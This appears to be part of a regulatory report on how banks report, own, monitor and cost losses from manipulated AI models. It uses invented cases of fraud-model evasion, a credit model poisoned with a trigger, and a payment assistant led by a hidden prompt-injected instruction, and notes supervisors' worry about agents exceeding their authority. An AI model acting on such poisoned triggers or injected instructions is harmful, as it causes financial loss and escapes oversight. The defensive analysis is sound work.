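#### Which models are high-risk

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, with an exception for systems "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". The credit model is therefore high-risk and the fraud model isn't. Paying invoices isn't on the list, so the assistant isn't high-risk either.

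Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their use. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model err. This list covers the attacks in both the credit case and the fraud case. But because of the exception for fraud detection, a bank has no duty under Article 15 to protect its fraud model from evasion, even though criminals have an obvious reason to try it.

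A breach of Article 15 is a serious incident under Article 73 only if one of the listed harms followed. The supplier in the credit case may have neglected its training data, but nobody was injured, and the wrong approvals didn't obviously breach anyone's rights. The bank's €1.2 million loss could still amount to serious harm to property, though it is unclear from the definition whether a purely financial loss counts.

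#### Relief for firms that already report

Under the Act, providers of listed high-risk systems need to report only breaches of fundamental rights if other EU law already imposes equivalent reporting on them. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* applies this to AI in financial services, where DORA already covers major ICT incidents, and gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example of what firms would still have to report.

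This relief would help a bank that built its own credit model. It probably doesn't help the supplier in the credit case, because DORA requires financial firms, not their software suppliers, to report incidents. The supplier may therefore have to consider all four harms, while a bank that built an identical model itself considers one.

#### Dates after the 2026 omnibus

The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute (2026), postponed the high-risk rules but left Article 73 unchanged, so the article has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that define high-risk systems, along with Article 15 and the deployer's duties, apply to credit scoring only from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices only from 2 August 2028. Until the definition applies, banks and their suppliers probably have nothing to report under Article 73.

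Even then, the Act will cover a system already on the market or in service only if its design changes significantly after that date. A credit model installed in 2026 could stay outside the Act for years. It is unclear whether retraining the model on clean data would bring it under the Act, since retraining changes the parameters but not necessarily the design.

The omnibus also allows some providers to meet the cyber security part of Article 15 by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products.

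### The US 36-hour rule

In 2021, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted a joint rule on computer-security incidents at banks. The first part of the test is whether an occurrence, with or without an attacker, caused "actual harm" to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or the information in it.

The second part decides whether the bank must notify its regulator. The incident must have "materially disrupted or degraded" one of the following, or be reasonably likely to do so:

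- the bank's ability to operate or to serve "a material portion of its customer base"
- a business line whose failure would cause a material loss of revenue, profit or franchise value
- operations whose failure would threaten US financial stability

The bank must notify its regulator as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after determining that such an incident has occurred. A company that provides services to banks must alert the affected banks if an incident materially disrupts or degrades those services for at least four hours, or is reasonably likely to do so.

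None of the three cases would normally meet the second part at a large US bank. The credit model made 120 wrong decisions out of 400,000, so it would be hard to argue that lending had materially degraded. If the bank suspended the model and had to stop consumer lending for a week while it found a replacement, it might have to report that disruption, even though the 14 months of manipulated approvals had not been reportable.

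### The tests applied to the three cases

| Test | Fraud case | Credit case | Assistant case |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA: is it an incident? | Depends on whether passing a fraud check "compromises the security" of a system, or stolen cards harm the "authenticity" of payment data | Yes, probably: the corrupted model is in systems "used by the financial entity" | Yes: the attack harmed the "integrity" of data that the system processed |
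| DORA: is it major? | Yes, if it is an incident: over "24 hours" and over €100,000 | Yes, on the same two thresholds | Depends on whether paying suppliers supports a "critical or important function", and on the total cost |
| AI Act, from December 2027: is it serious? | No: "detecting financial fraud" is exempt | Depends on "serious harm to property", and on whether the Act covers a model of that age | No: paying invoices isn't a listed high-risk use |
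| US rule: must the bank notify? | No: no "material portion" of customers lost service | No, unless suspending the model "materially disrupted" lending | No, for the same reason as the fraud case |

### How a working model escapes the tests

Several of these tests suit outages better than wrong decisions. If card payments fail for three hours and 12% of the bank's customers can't pay, the incident meets DORA's thresholds for clients and downtime, even if nobody loses money. The fraud case involves no downtime, and if the criminals used 400 cards at a bank with a million cardholders, they affected 0.04% of its clients. The case qualifies under DORA only because there are also thresholds for duration and cost.

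Those two measures would miss some failures that harm customers more than the bank. Suppose someone poisoned the credit model so that it refused 120 good applicants from one employer. If the bank would have earned €600 from each loan, it lost €72,000 in revenue. The applicants may not count as clients, because they never received the service. The incident might have lasted over 24 hours but met no other threshold.

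The AI Act could cover a reversed version of the credit attack, in which the model wrongly refuses credit to an employer's staff. If most of the staff belonged to one ethnic minority, the refusals might breach anti-discrimination law. In the original case, the model wrongly approved people, and the bank bore the loss. Which law applies can therefore depend on whether the attack causes approvals or refusals, even though the attack code is the same.

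Physical harm is an even worse indicator. The first two harms in the AI Act's definition concern health and critical infrastructure, which a manipulated credit model is very unlikely to affect. A bank that screens incidents by asking whether anyone was hurt or any service stopped would miss all three cases. It should also ask how many decisions were wrong, how long the errors continued and who bore the loss.

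### When the clock starts

A bank doesn't miss its reporting deadline simply because an attack began 14 months ago. The deadlines run from what the firm knows or decides:

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Awareness of the incident, and its classification as major | 4 hours after classification and no later than 24 hours after awareness |
| AI Act | Awareness of the serious incident by the provider or, where applicable, the deployer | 15 days, or sooner if a causal link to the AI system is established or reasonably likely |
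| US rule | The bank's determination that it must notify | 36 hours |

The AI Act sets shorter reporting deadlines for the most serious incidents: ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets DORA's time limits for reporting incidents. If a firm classifies an incident as major more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it, the firm has four hours from the classification to report the incident.

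Suppose an analyst in the credit case notices at 10:00 on Monday that many bad loans name the same employer. On Wednesday afternoon, the replay shows that changing the name turns approvals into refusals, and at 17:00 the bank classifies the incident as major. The initial notification is due by 21:00. If the bank sends it at 20:00, the intermediate report is due by 20:00 on Saturday, since the Commission's weekend extension doesn't apply to a bank's first two reports. The final report is due a month after the intermediate report or its latest update.

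The supplier may not have traced its training data by the reporting deadline. A bank that can't meet a deadline must tell the supervisor before that deadline passes and explain why.

It is less clear when the bank became aware of the incident. On Monday the analyst saw a cluster of bad loans, which could have had an innocent cause. The regulation doesn't state how much suspicion amounts to awareness, or how long a bank may take to classify an incident. The US rule also sets no deadline for the bank's determination. This gives firms time to investigate, but also lets a slow or reluctant firm put off its report. The bank should record separately when the first alert came, when someone recognised a possible incident, and when the bank classified it, so that it can justify any gaps.

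A cause graded as "suspected" is enough for a first report if the thresholds are met, because the initial notification calls for possible causes, and for the incident's origin only where that information is available. If the bank later finds that the event wasn't major, it can reclassify the event on the form and give its reasons.

#### Duration has a different starting point

A bank measures an incident's duration from when the incident began. If it can't establish that time, it uses the time of detection. If it learns that the incident began before detection, it uses the first trace in its logs or other data.

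In the credit case, if the supplier can't date the tampering, the best starting point is the first wrong approval. The duration is then 14 months, well over the 24-hour threshold. Under this rule, a silent compromise will almost always meet the duration threshold by the time someone finds it.

If the AI Act's 15-day reporting period starts when the bank becomes aware of the incident, and the bank waits ten days to tell the supplier, the supplier has only five days left to report. The supplier must also inform the authorities before altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later study of the cause. A contract for a high-risk model should therefore state how quickly each side must tell the other about a suspected manipulation.

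### Whether AI incidents need separate reports

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists four aims for Article 73: to detect risks early, hold providers accountable, allow quick action and build public trust. Early detection matters most in the credit case because other lenders may be using the same model, and each may have only a few dozen bad loans, too few to reveal a pattern. One report from the supplier could lead all of them to check.

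Separate reports could also show how often these failures happen. The DORA form has no field for AI, so a supervisor can't count incidents involving manipulated models without reading the descriptions.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has proposed a common framework for reporting AI incidents, and the Commission wants to align its own approach with that framework. The OECD's definition of an AI incident includes harm to property, even if the harm is not serious. If "property" is read broadly, this definition could cover all three invented cases, including the two that the AI Act leaves out. However, the framework is voluntary. If governments made it compulsory, such a broad definition would produce many reports of routine fraud.

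The main argument against separate reports is that they take up investigators' time when it is most needed. The European Commission limited the content of DORA's first notification for this reason. A bank that developed its own credit model could have to send the same supervisor a DORA report and then an AI Act report about the same event, because the Act generally gives financial supervisors responsibility for banks' high-risk AI. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes yet another form, for providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk.

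Duplicate reports can also make the data worse. If one authority dates the credit case from the first wrong loan and another dates it from the supplier's discovery, their totals for a given year will differ. Unless the reports share a reference number, a researcher could easily count the event twice.

Current proposals for financial firms mostly aim to combine reports. The Financial Stability Board's Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), published in 2025, gives authorities a common set of fields for operational incidents, including cyber incidents. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point, run by the EU's cyber security agency, where firms could file reports under several laws, including DORA. Neither would make a manipulated model reportable unless the underlying law already covers it.

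For banks, adding fields to the DORA form seems better than creating another report. Two would be enough to start with: whether someone manipulated a model, and whether they did so through its inputs, instructions, training data or files. But a separate reporting duty on suppliers would add information that no bank could provide. DORA doesn't require suppliers to report incidents to a supervisor, and in the credit case only the supplier knows which other lenders bought the model.

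## Deciding which team owns the risk and its monitoring

The credit case has no obvious owner inside the bank. The lending department uses the model, the model risk team approved it, the supplier managers signed the contract, and the security team knows most about tampering. The bank should choose an owner before anything goes wrong. Otherwise, the supplier may replace the model and a reporting deadline may pass while the four teams discuss who is responsible.

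### The three lines of defence

Large financial firms commonly divide responsibility for risk into three "lines of defence". People in the first line run the business and its technology, and own the resulting risks. Risk and compliance staff form the second line, which sets the rules and challenges the first line's decisions. Internal auditors, the third line, check whether the other two are doing their jobs. Firms separate these roles so that the person who wants to use a model isn't the only one judging whether it is safe.

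*AI Risk Management in the Financial Services Sector* (2026), by Australia's Actuaries Institute and UTS Human Technology Institute, adapts this scheme to AI. In its version, the first line decides whether to deploy a system, initially assesses its risk, installs technical controls and manages the supplier. The second line checks that assessment and independently validates the riskier models. Auditors test whether the systems in use match the ones the firm approved.

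Five teams are likely to deal with a manipulated model. Banks organise them differently, but a typical division looks like this:

| Team | Usual line | What it controls | What it often can't see or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | First | Access, security logs, screening for prompt injection | Whether a valid payment or loan was a bad decision |
| Fraud | First | Blocking thresholds, customer disputes | Whether the model has a weakness or the criminals were lucky |
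| Supplier management | First | Contracts, checks on suppliers, contact with them | How a supplier's model works |
| Model risk | Second | Approval, validation, the list of models | Individual payments, a supplier's training data |
| Operational risk | Second | Loss records, reviews of process controls | Technical evidence, unless another team provides it |

The lending and accounts departments aren't in the table, although they rely on the credit model and the assistant every day. The Actuaries Institute and UTS Human Technology Institute found that firms often make a technology executive responsible for safe AI, while other departments use the systems. As a result, people who understand a particular use may have too little say in whether to deploy the system. Their survey had 27 respondents from financial services, so it is only weak evidence about the industry.

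### How each case falls between two teams

Neither the fraud team nor the model risk team clearly owns the fraud case. The fraud team receives disputes about 4,000 payments, refunds the cardholders and blocks the cards. The model risk team sees that the model's overall accuracy has hardly changed, because 4,000 payments are a tiny share of what a large bank processes in ten weeks. Both teams have done their usual work, and nobody has asked whether one group is testing the threshold. The Australian framework lists attacks that evade a fraud detection model as a cyber risk, which would bring in a third team. The chief information security officer would then own the risk, though security staff rarely see card disputes.

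In the credit case, the gap is between the model risk and supplier management teams. Supplier managers can ask whether the supplier is solvent and has passed a security audit, while model validators can test whether approved borrowers repay. Either team could ask where the training data came from, but the supplier managers may not know how to judge the answer, and the validators may have no contractual right to one. Each team can easily assume that the other has checked the data's origin.

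The assistant case falls between security and operational risk. The security team finds a normal login and an authorised approval. The operational risk team finds an employee who approved a payment to the wrong account, and may recommend more training. Finding the hidden instruction requires reading the text the model received. The security team would do this if it suspected an attack, but it has no reason to suspect one when the loss is recorded as a processing mistake.

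### What the US model risk guidance covers

The guidance that the three US agencies issued in April 2026 (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC) replaced the 2011 guidance usually called SR 11-7. The OCC also withdrew its model risk handbook, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. US examiners therefore no longer have separate OCC guidance for a model like the one in the credit case and must rely on the general principles.

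The credit model meets the guidance's definition of a model because it is a complex method that estimates how likely an applicant is to repay. The fraud model also meets the definition. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that this definition is narrower than the 2011 one, which did not require complexity and also included methods based on mathematical theories.

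The assistant is outside the guidance because the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI. It might have been outside even without that exclusion, since a drafted payment is hard to describe as a quantitative estimate.

#### What "non-binding" means

The agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion previously. According to Orrick, however, a footnote preserves their power to act against illegal conduct, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor model risk management. A bank is therefore safe from criticism merely for keeping no list of its models, but it may face action if it loses a great deal of money through a model that nobody was monitoring.

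The agencies also removed much of the detail about roles. The 2011 guidance discussed validators' reporting lines, pay and authority to challenge developers. Under the new text, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, regardless of how the bank is organised. This gives banks more freedom, but they can't use the guidance to determine who owns a manipulated model.

The principles still apply to a bought model when the supplier withholds information or the bank can't validate it. In the credit case, the model risk team therefore can't hand the whole problem to the supplier managers just because it never saw the training data.

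#### The argument over the exclusion

The agencies' reason for the exclusion, that the technology is changing too quickly, is partly convincing. A validator may spend three months testing a language model only to find that the supplier has replaced it. The American Banker column *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* also attributes the exclusion to the pace of change, but argues that such systems still need to be governed.

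Another column there, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, is more critical. It accepts that the 2011 guidance suited language models badly and slowed careful use of them, but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges its AI agents. Under the old guidance, every model had an owner and an independent validator. Agents often work in chains, so it is harder to tell whose error caused a loss. The column asks whether a bank could immediately name the person, not just the committee, accountable for each agent in its critical processes.

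That is a good question to ask about the assistant in the invented case. The complaint about the missing framework has weakened since the spring because the OCC has published one for its examiners.

#### The duties that remain

Orrick advises banks to rely on their broader risk management and governance for the excluded systems. Consumer protection law, the 36-hour notification rule and the general requirement to operate safely apply whether or not a system counts as a model.

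The US agencies' 2023 guidance on suppliers also applies until they finish its replacement. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* describes the proposed new version, with comments due by 16 November 2026. It would let banks match their checks to the risk of each supplier and accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical. Under the proposal, a bank could accept not seeing the credit model's training data, though it would be wise to record who made that decision.

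In April, the agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI. They had not issued it by mid-June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. It is unclear whether they have done so since. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports on a separate request, in which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) asked how it should examine banks' technology, including their response to AI threats. That request concerns the FDIC's own inspections and doesn't replace the joint request on model risk.

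### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. Following an executive order, US federal agencies now use "super intelligence" to mean AI, including today's systems. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) calls the framework the first AI-specific one from a federal bank regulator. The framework applies mostly to generative and agentic systems, while the April guidance still covers the rest. It creates no new requirements for banks.

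Two points in the OCC's framework come close to describing a model integrity failure. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* explains that the OCC accepts that an AI system can keep running normally while taking harmful actions. The OCC therefore suggests automatic stops, limits on how many actions a system can take in a given time, and ways to suspend an agent. The OCC also lists prompt injection and the poisoning of data and models among the threats. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that attackers can use such methods without a conventional network intrusion.

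The OCC suggests a list that links each use of AI to its owner, supplier, permissions, monitoring and fallback arrangements. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), senior management may also name accountable executives. This is nearly what the American Banker column asked for, except that the OCC makes it optional and the critics would prefer a requirement.

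#### How closely to supervise the assistant

The OCC ties the strength of controls to what happens if a system fails. A simple program that can start payments may need tighter controls than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers. Tier 4 is for tools under human control that expose no customer or financial data, and Tier 1 is for systems with considerable autonomy that could harm customers or cause financial loss. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) lists the OCC's examples, which put real-time credit decisions in Tier 1 and lending decisions that people make with AI assistance in Tier 2.

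The invoice assistant isn't among those examples. It can draft a payment but can't send one, which supports a lower tier. But the OCC warns against approvals that exist only in form, and wants reviewers to have the information, expertise and authority to reject what the system proposes. The employee who approved the assistant's payment saw only the model's draft, so the bank shouldn't count that approval as a strong control when choosing the tier. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) predicts that examiners will look harder at payment agents and at systems that release payments held on suspicion of fraud.

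### How the UK and Canadian rules differ

The UK and Canada define models more broadly. The UK definition, in the Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA) supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, allows for qualitative output. Moody's *One inventory, one lifecycle* describes SS1/23 as extending model risk management to decision-support tools and to AI components inside a workflow, so the invoice assistant would probably count as a model. The PRA also asks each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for its model risk framework, so a UK bank knows who should settle a dispute between teams.

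Canada's *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to banks and insurers, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning methods.

| Rules | Fraud and credit models | Assistant | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance, April 2026 | Covered | Excluded | No enforceable standards |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | Mostly left to the April guidance | Covered | A resource for examiners |
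| UK SS1/23 | Covered | Probably covered | Supervisory expectations, mainly for banks that use their own models to calculate capital |
| Canadian E-23, from May 2027 | Covered | Probably covered | Supervisory expectations for all federally regulated financial institutions |

An international bank could therefore list the same assistant as a model in London but not in New York. Listing it everywhere would be simpler. But the broader definitions give validators many more systems to deal with, and they won't learn much about prompt injection from the methods they use on a credit model.

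### Lists of controls

Two US publications offer controls for systems that the April guidance leaves out. The Treasury's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, from February 2026, adapts NIST's general AI risk framework to financial firms. It sets control objectives according to how far a firm has adopted AI, so a bank with one invoice assistant has less to do than one with hundreds of agents.

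NIST first published a preliminary draft of its cybersecurity profile for AI in December 2025. A profile applies the outcomes in NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework*, such as detecting an attack and recovering from it, to a particular setting. This one covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The first is the most relevant to manipulated models.

Both are useful for finding a missing control, but someone still has to carry out each control objective. The NIST profile could also give the security team too much responsibility, because it is based on a cyber security framework. Security staff can protect the fraud model's file and log access to it, but they are badly placed to decide whether the blocking threshold is too high, since a lower one would stop more honest customers from paying.

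### A separate AI category or a flag

The Actuaries Institute and UTS Human Technology Institute found five approaches to classifying AI risk among financial firms. Some firms treat it as a major category of its own, like credit risk. Others treat it as an amplifier of existing risks, a theme to review from time to time, or an emerging risk to watch. Some haven't classified it at all.

They recommend combining the first two approaches. In daily management, the bank treats AI as an amplifier of existing risks, so each risk stays with the specialists who already handle it. Prompt injection goes on the security team's risk register, and a chatbot that invents answers stays with model risk. In reports to the board, the bank treats AI as a material risk, meaning one important enough for the board to follow. Each team tags the AI-related entries in its register so the bank can filter them into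 a single view.

Applied to the three invented losses, the choice looks like this:

| Method | What the bank's totals show |
|---|---|
| No AI label | €1,885,000 spread across fraud, lending and payments, with no AI total |
| AI as a separate category that replaces the existing one | An AI total of €1,885,000, but a card fraud total that is €600,000 too low |
| AI as an additional category, with no adjustment | An AI total of €1,885,000, and an overall total twice as high as it should be |
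| A flag on existing categories | An AI total of €1,885,000, with the other totals unchanged |

The flag gives the best accounts, but a separate category usually comes with a budget, a senior executive and a place on the board's agenda. An executive who manages only a flag has to persuade several departments to do the work. A separate AI team would have trouble too, because it would need to understand card fraud, lending and invoices as well as the people who already run them do. It would also create new boundaries for teams to argue about. Many fraud models have used machine learning for years, and moving them all to an AI team would take them away from the fraud specialists.

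The OCC similarly tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category, and it doesn't require banks to set a separate risk appetite (how much risk the board will accept) for AI. Moody's, which advises banks, argues for a single list of models. It warns that parallel lists create blind spots, especially when one product combines conventional statistics with machine learning. For example, the credit model's supplier might add a language model that reads payslips and passes the applicant's income to the original model. If the two models are on separate lists, each team may check only its own model, leaving the income figure that passes between them unchecked.

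A flag works only if people use it. In the Australian survey, fewer than one in three financial respondents had any AI-specific item on their risk register, yet 74% rated their risk management as effective for AI. The flag also has to appear on loss records as well as risk registers, because registers list possible events and can't be used to total actual losses. For EU banks, the flag has to be internal. An "AI" flag alone is too broad, because it would group a poisoned credit model with a chatbot that misquoted a fee, so the bank also needs the "model manipulated" field.

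### What supervisors asked in autumn 2026

Supervisors have been asking banks about some of these arrangements directly. In June, US examiners were already asking about suppliers, subcontractors and "kill switches" in higher-risk uses such as lending and sanctions screening, CNA reported. By October their questions had turned more towards agents. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed people, gives the most detail. The three US agencies wanted to know:

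- what limits banks place on AI agents, and how they stop an agent from exceeding its authority
- who monitors and approves the agents' actions
- whether the bank can trace and audit an agent's decisions
- whether people still take part in important decisions
- how the bank would shut an autonomous system down
- whether it uses technology developed in China

European supervisors were more concerned with recovery. The European Central Bank gave lenders until the end of October to produce plans against AI-enabled cyber threats. Supervisors also asked euro area banks to map their own and their suppliers' use of AI, and to make sure they could shut down and restart systems in a controlled way. UK supervisors encouraged the largest banks to look at "bare metal" recovery, in which a bank can restart on systems entirely independent of its main ones.

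The American questions would help in the assistant case, because a bank that could answer them would have a log of the payment request and somebody able to disable the tool. The European interest in recovery is less relevant to a manipulated model, because clean computers would run the same poisoned credit model. The reported questions also focus on agents and cyber-attacks, and none covers criminals exploiting an ordinary fraud model. US supervisors were still gathering information at that point, and UK authorities preferred working with the industry to adding requirements, so a bank shouldn't wait for either before deciding which team owns the risk.

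### One record and one lead owner

The simplest arrangement gives each event one record and one lead owner. The security ticket, fraud file, model review and supplier correspondence should all carry the same event number. Teams can keep their own notes, but only the shared record should hold the dates, cause and amount.

The lead owner should be the head of the business process in which the model made its wrong decisions, which in the credit case is the head of consumer lending. This differs a little from the Australian advice, which gives prompt injection to the security chief. That works for a risk register, where the bank lists prompt injection in advance, but after a loss the bank often doesn't know the cause for weeks. If ownership followed the cause, the credit case would start with the lending department, move to model risk after the replay, move to security when somebody found false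 training records, and possibly move back if those turned out to be a clerk's mistake. Assigning ownership by business process avoids these transfers because the process stays the same throughout.

A business head who is the lead owner may prefer to call an event bad luck, because business heads have the most to lose from an embarrassing record. The operational risk team should therefore have to agree before the lead owner can close the record or decide its classification, which keeps the first and second lines separate.

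The other duties go to named people with deputies, since an attack may come to light on a Saturday:

| Duty | Fraud case | Credit case | Assistant case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead owner | Head of card payments | Head of consumer lending | Head of accounts payable |
| Detection | Fraud analyst, who links disputed payments | Lending analyst, who compares defaults by employer and other groups | Security analyst, who reviews prompts and tool calls |
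| Validation | Model risk | Model risk, using the supplier's evidence | Model risk, with attack tests by security |
| Supplier contact | None, if the bank built the model | Supplier manager | Supplier manager, if the bank bought the assistant |
| Shutdown | Fraud duty manager | Lending duty manager | Accounts duty manager, with security able to act alone |

Whoever is responsible for detection needs access to the data required to find the pattern. Validation includes testing the repaired model before it returns to use. US guidance doesn't assign this duty to anyone for the assistant, so the bank has to assign it in writing. The security team should design the test attacks, and the model risk team should decide whether the results are good enough.

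The supplier manager needs a contract that requires the supplier to report suspected manipulation, give notice before changing the model, preserve the version in use and cooperate with an investigation. The contract should also let the bank test the model and stop using it. Without these terms, the supplier could refuse the supplier manager's request for the training records in the credit case.

#### Shutting a model down

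The person with the authority to stop a model should be able to do so without waiting for a committee. In the fraud case, the criminals take an average of about €8,600 a day, so waiting five days for a meeting costs around €43,000.

A shutdown can leave the model running with extra controls. Turning off the fraud model would help other criminals, so the duty manager should instead lower the threshold or add a temporary rule for payments that match the pattern. In the credit case, staff could review every application that names the employer, which would add only about nine of the suspicious applications a month, plus any genuine ones. If other triggers seem likely, the bank may have to suspend automatic approvals. The duty manager can remove the assistant's access to the payment tool, and staff can enter invoices by hand.

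Each choice needs a tested fallback. It also needs limits, such as how long a temporary rule may last before the lead owner reviews it, because a rule that blocks €150 payments at midday will also block many legitimate ones, such as office lunch orders.

#### Small banks and practice runs

A small bank may not have five separate teams. The Australian framework allows one senior person to manage AI risk day to day, provided someone else can challenge that person's decisions. One employee could handle detection, supplier contact and shutdown, but a second person should agree to the classification and to closing the record.

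The bank should rehearse the arrangement at least once. A good exercise is to give the fraud team 40 of the disputed payments without mentioning an attack, and check whether anyone calls the model risk team. If nobody does, the bank can add a rule that automatically opens an event record after a set number of similar losses, whichever team notices them first.

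## Estimating the loss and checking insurance cover

The bank can add up what the three invented cases cost because they have already happened. To decide how much to spend on preventing the next one, it has to estimate how often such events occur and how large the losses can get, from very little past data.

### Why loss history is thin

Some manipulations go unnoticed, so nobody records them. Banks book others as card fraud or bad debts, as the bank in the credit case did for 14 months. Banks also have little reason to publish the ones they recognise.

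Banks share loss data through ORX, but the totals are too large for these events to stand out. ORX's *Gross op risk losses fall despite geopolitical and regulatory uncertainty* puts member banks' gross operational losses at €13.8 billion for one recent year. The three cases together equal about 0.014% of that total. According to Deloitte, ORX's taxonomy has an "AI/Machine learning" flag that banks can use to track AI incidents, but it is too broad to distinguish manipulated models from other AI incidents.

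Public incident databases alone can't show how often AI agents cause losses, because calculating a rate also requires the number of agents that ran without an incident. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) matched 10,036 of 10,037 public cyber incidents to kinds of loss that an AI agent could cause, but makes no claim about how often agents cause them.

Insurers can't yet fill the gap in loss data. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found no published claims history for any of the AI products. Two of the specialist insurers had been selling cover for less than two years. The paper also cites a companion study of 3,054 public AI incidents, which contained no case of model drift, although insurers claim that seven products cover it. Drift is common, so it probably goes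 unreported.

### Scenario analysis and FAIR

Without a loss history, banks use scenario analysis, in which people who know the business describe a plausible event and estimate its frequency and cost. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method from cyber security, gives these estimates a structure. In its simplest form,

expected annual loss = events per year × loss per event

The Actuaries Institute and UTS Human Technology Institute adapt FAIR to AI in five stages: the threat, the weakness it exploits, the resulting loss event, the range of possible losses, and the controls. They prefer this to the usual heat map, a grid of likelihood against impact, because very different losses can fall in the same square. Where data is limited, they also recommend giving the size of a loss as a range, such as its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.

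In one example, customers use prompt injection to make a bank's chatbot give unauthorised financial advice. The estimates are two to five attempts a month, a 10–25% chance of a loss each quarter, and a cost of $500,000 to $5 million per incident. This means roughly 0.4 to 1 losses a year, so the expected annual loss is between $200,000 and $5 million. With better controls, the estimates fall to a 1–3% chance each quarter and $100,000 to $1 million per incident, which gives an expected annual loss of $4,000 to $120,000. These figures are illustrative, but the highest expected loss with better controls is still below the lowest without them.

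Multiplying the lowest frequency by the lowest cost, and the highest frequency by the highest cost, makes the range of losses look wider than it probably is. Analysts often use a Monte Carlo simulation instead, which repeatedly draws a frequency and a cost from their ranges and shows how the resulting losses are spread. The simulation can't correct a poor guess about the frequency.

### When the loss grows with time

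The cost of a manipulated model often depends on how long it stays in use:

total loss = r × T + R + C

Here r is the loss per week or month, T is the time until the bank stops it, R is the cost of reviewing past decisions, and C covers other costs, such as the investigation.

In the fraud case, r is €60,000 a week. If the losses are the same each week, stopping the criminals after five weeks instead of ten saves €300,000. But criminals may start small while they learn what works. If their weekly takings grew by the same amount every week and still totalled €600,000 over ten weeks, they would take only about €164,000 in the first five, and stopping them then would save €436,000. Faster detection saves less if the criminals take most of the money early.

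The fault in the credit case costs the bank about €86,000 a month, so finding it after seven months would save roughly €600,000. If the bank relies on missed payments to detect the fault, and it takes five months for enough borrowers to default, it will by then have made loans that will lose it about €430,000. Most of that loss won't be visible on the day of discovery, because some borrowers will still be paying. ORX's *Understanding how operational risk losses mature* (2026) describes large operational losses that keep growing for years after the first report. An estimate should therefore include future losses on loans the bank has already made.

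In the assistant case, the loss from a single payment doesn't grow. Speed matters because the receiving bank may still be able to return the money.

#### Reviewing past decisions

The bank also has to check what else the model got wrong. The table assumes that staff time costs €50 an hour:

| Review | Time per item | Cost of review | Direct loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud case: 50,000 payments that resemble the pattern | 3 minutes | €125,000 | €600,000 |
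| Credit case, trigger known: 1,000 applications naming the employer | 30 minutes | €25,000 | €1.2 million |
| Credit case, trigger unknown: all 160,000 approved loans | 30 minutes | €4 million | €1.2 million |
| Assistant case: 1,000 invoices flagged by a detector | 15 minutes | €12,500 | €85,000 |

If the bank can't identify the trigger, the review could cost more than three times as much as the bad loans, so the bank would probably check a sample and accept some risk of missing bad loans. It would be worth paying an analyst to spend a few weeks looking for the trigger.

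#### When nobody knows the frequency

Without other costs, an event like the credit case costs €1.225 million if the bank knows the trigger and €5.2 million if it doesn't and reviews everything. The expected annual loss also depends on how often such an event happens:

| Cost of one event | Once in 100 years | Once in 20 years | Once in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1.225 million | €12,250 | €61,250 | €245,000 |
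| €5.2 million | €52,000 | €260,000 | €1.04 million |

If the bank knew that the event happened once in 20 years, its highest loss estimate would be about four times its lowest. If the frequency could be anything from once in 100 years to once in five, the highest estimate is 85 times the lowest. Estimating the cost of each event more precisely does little to narrow that range.

A clean record doesn't help much in estimating frequency either. A bank that has seen no such event in ten years can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 0.3 a year. If it would notice only half of these events, that limit rises to 0.6. Sixty banks with ten clean years each could together rule out a rate above once in 200 years per bank, but only if they would all have recognised and labelled the event.

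The bank should also report the frequency and size of losses separately. If an event happens once in 20 years, about 95% of years have no loss, so the 90th percentile of the annual loss is zero, and a board that saw only that figure would conclude there was no risk.

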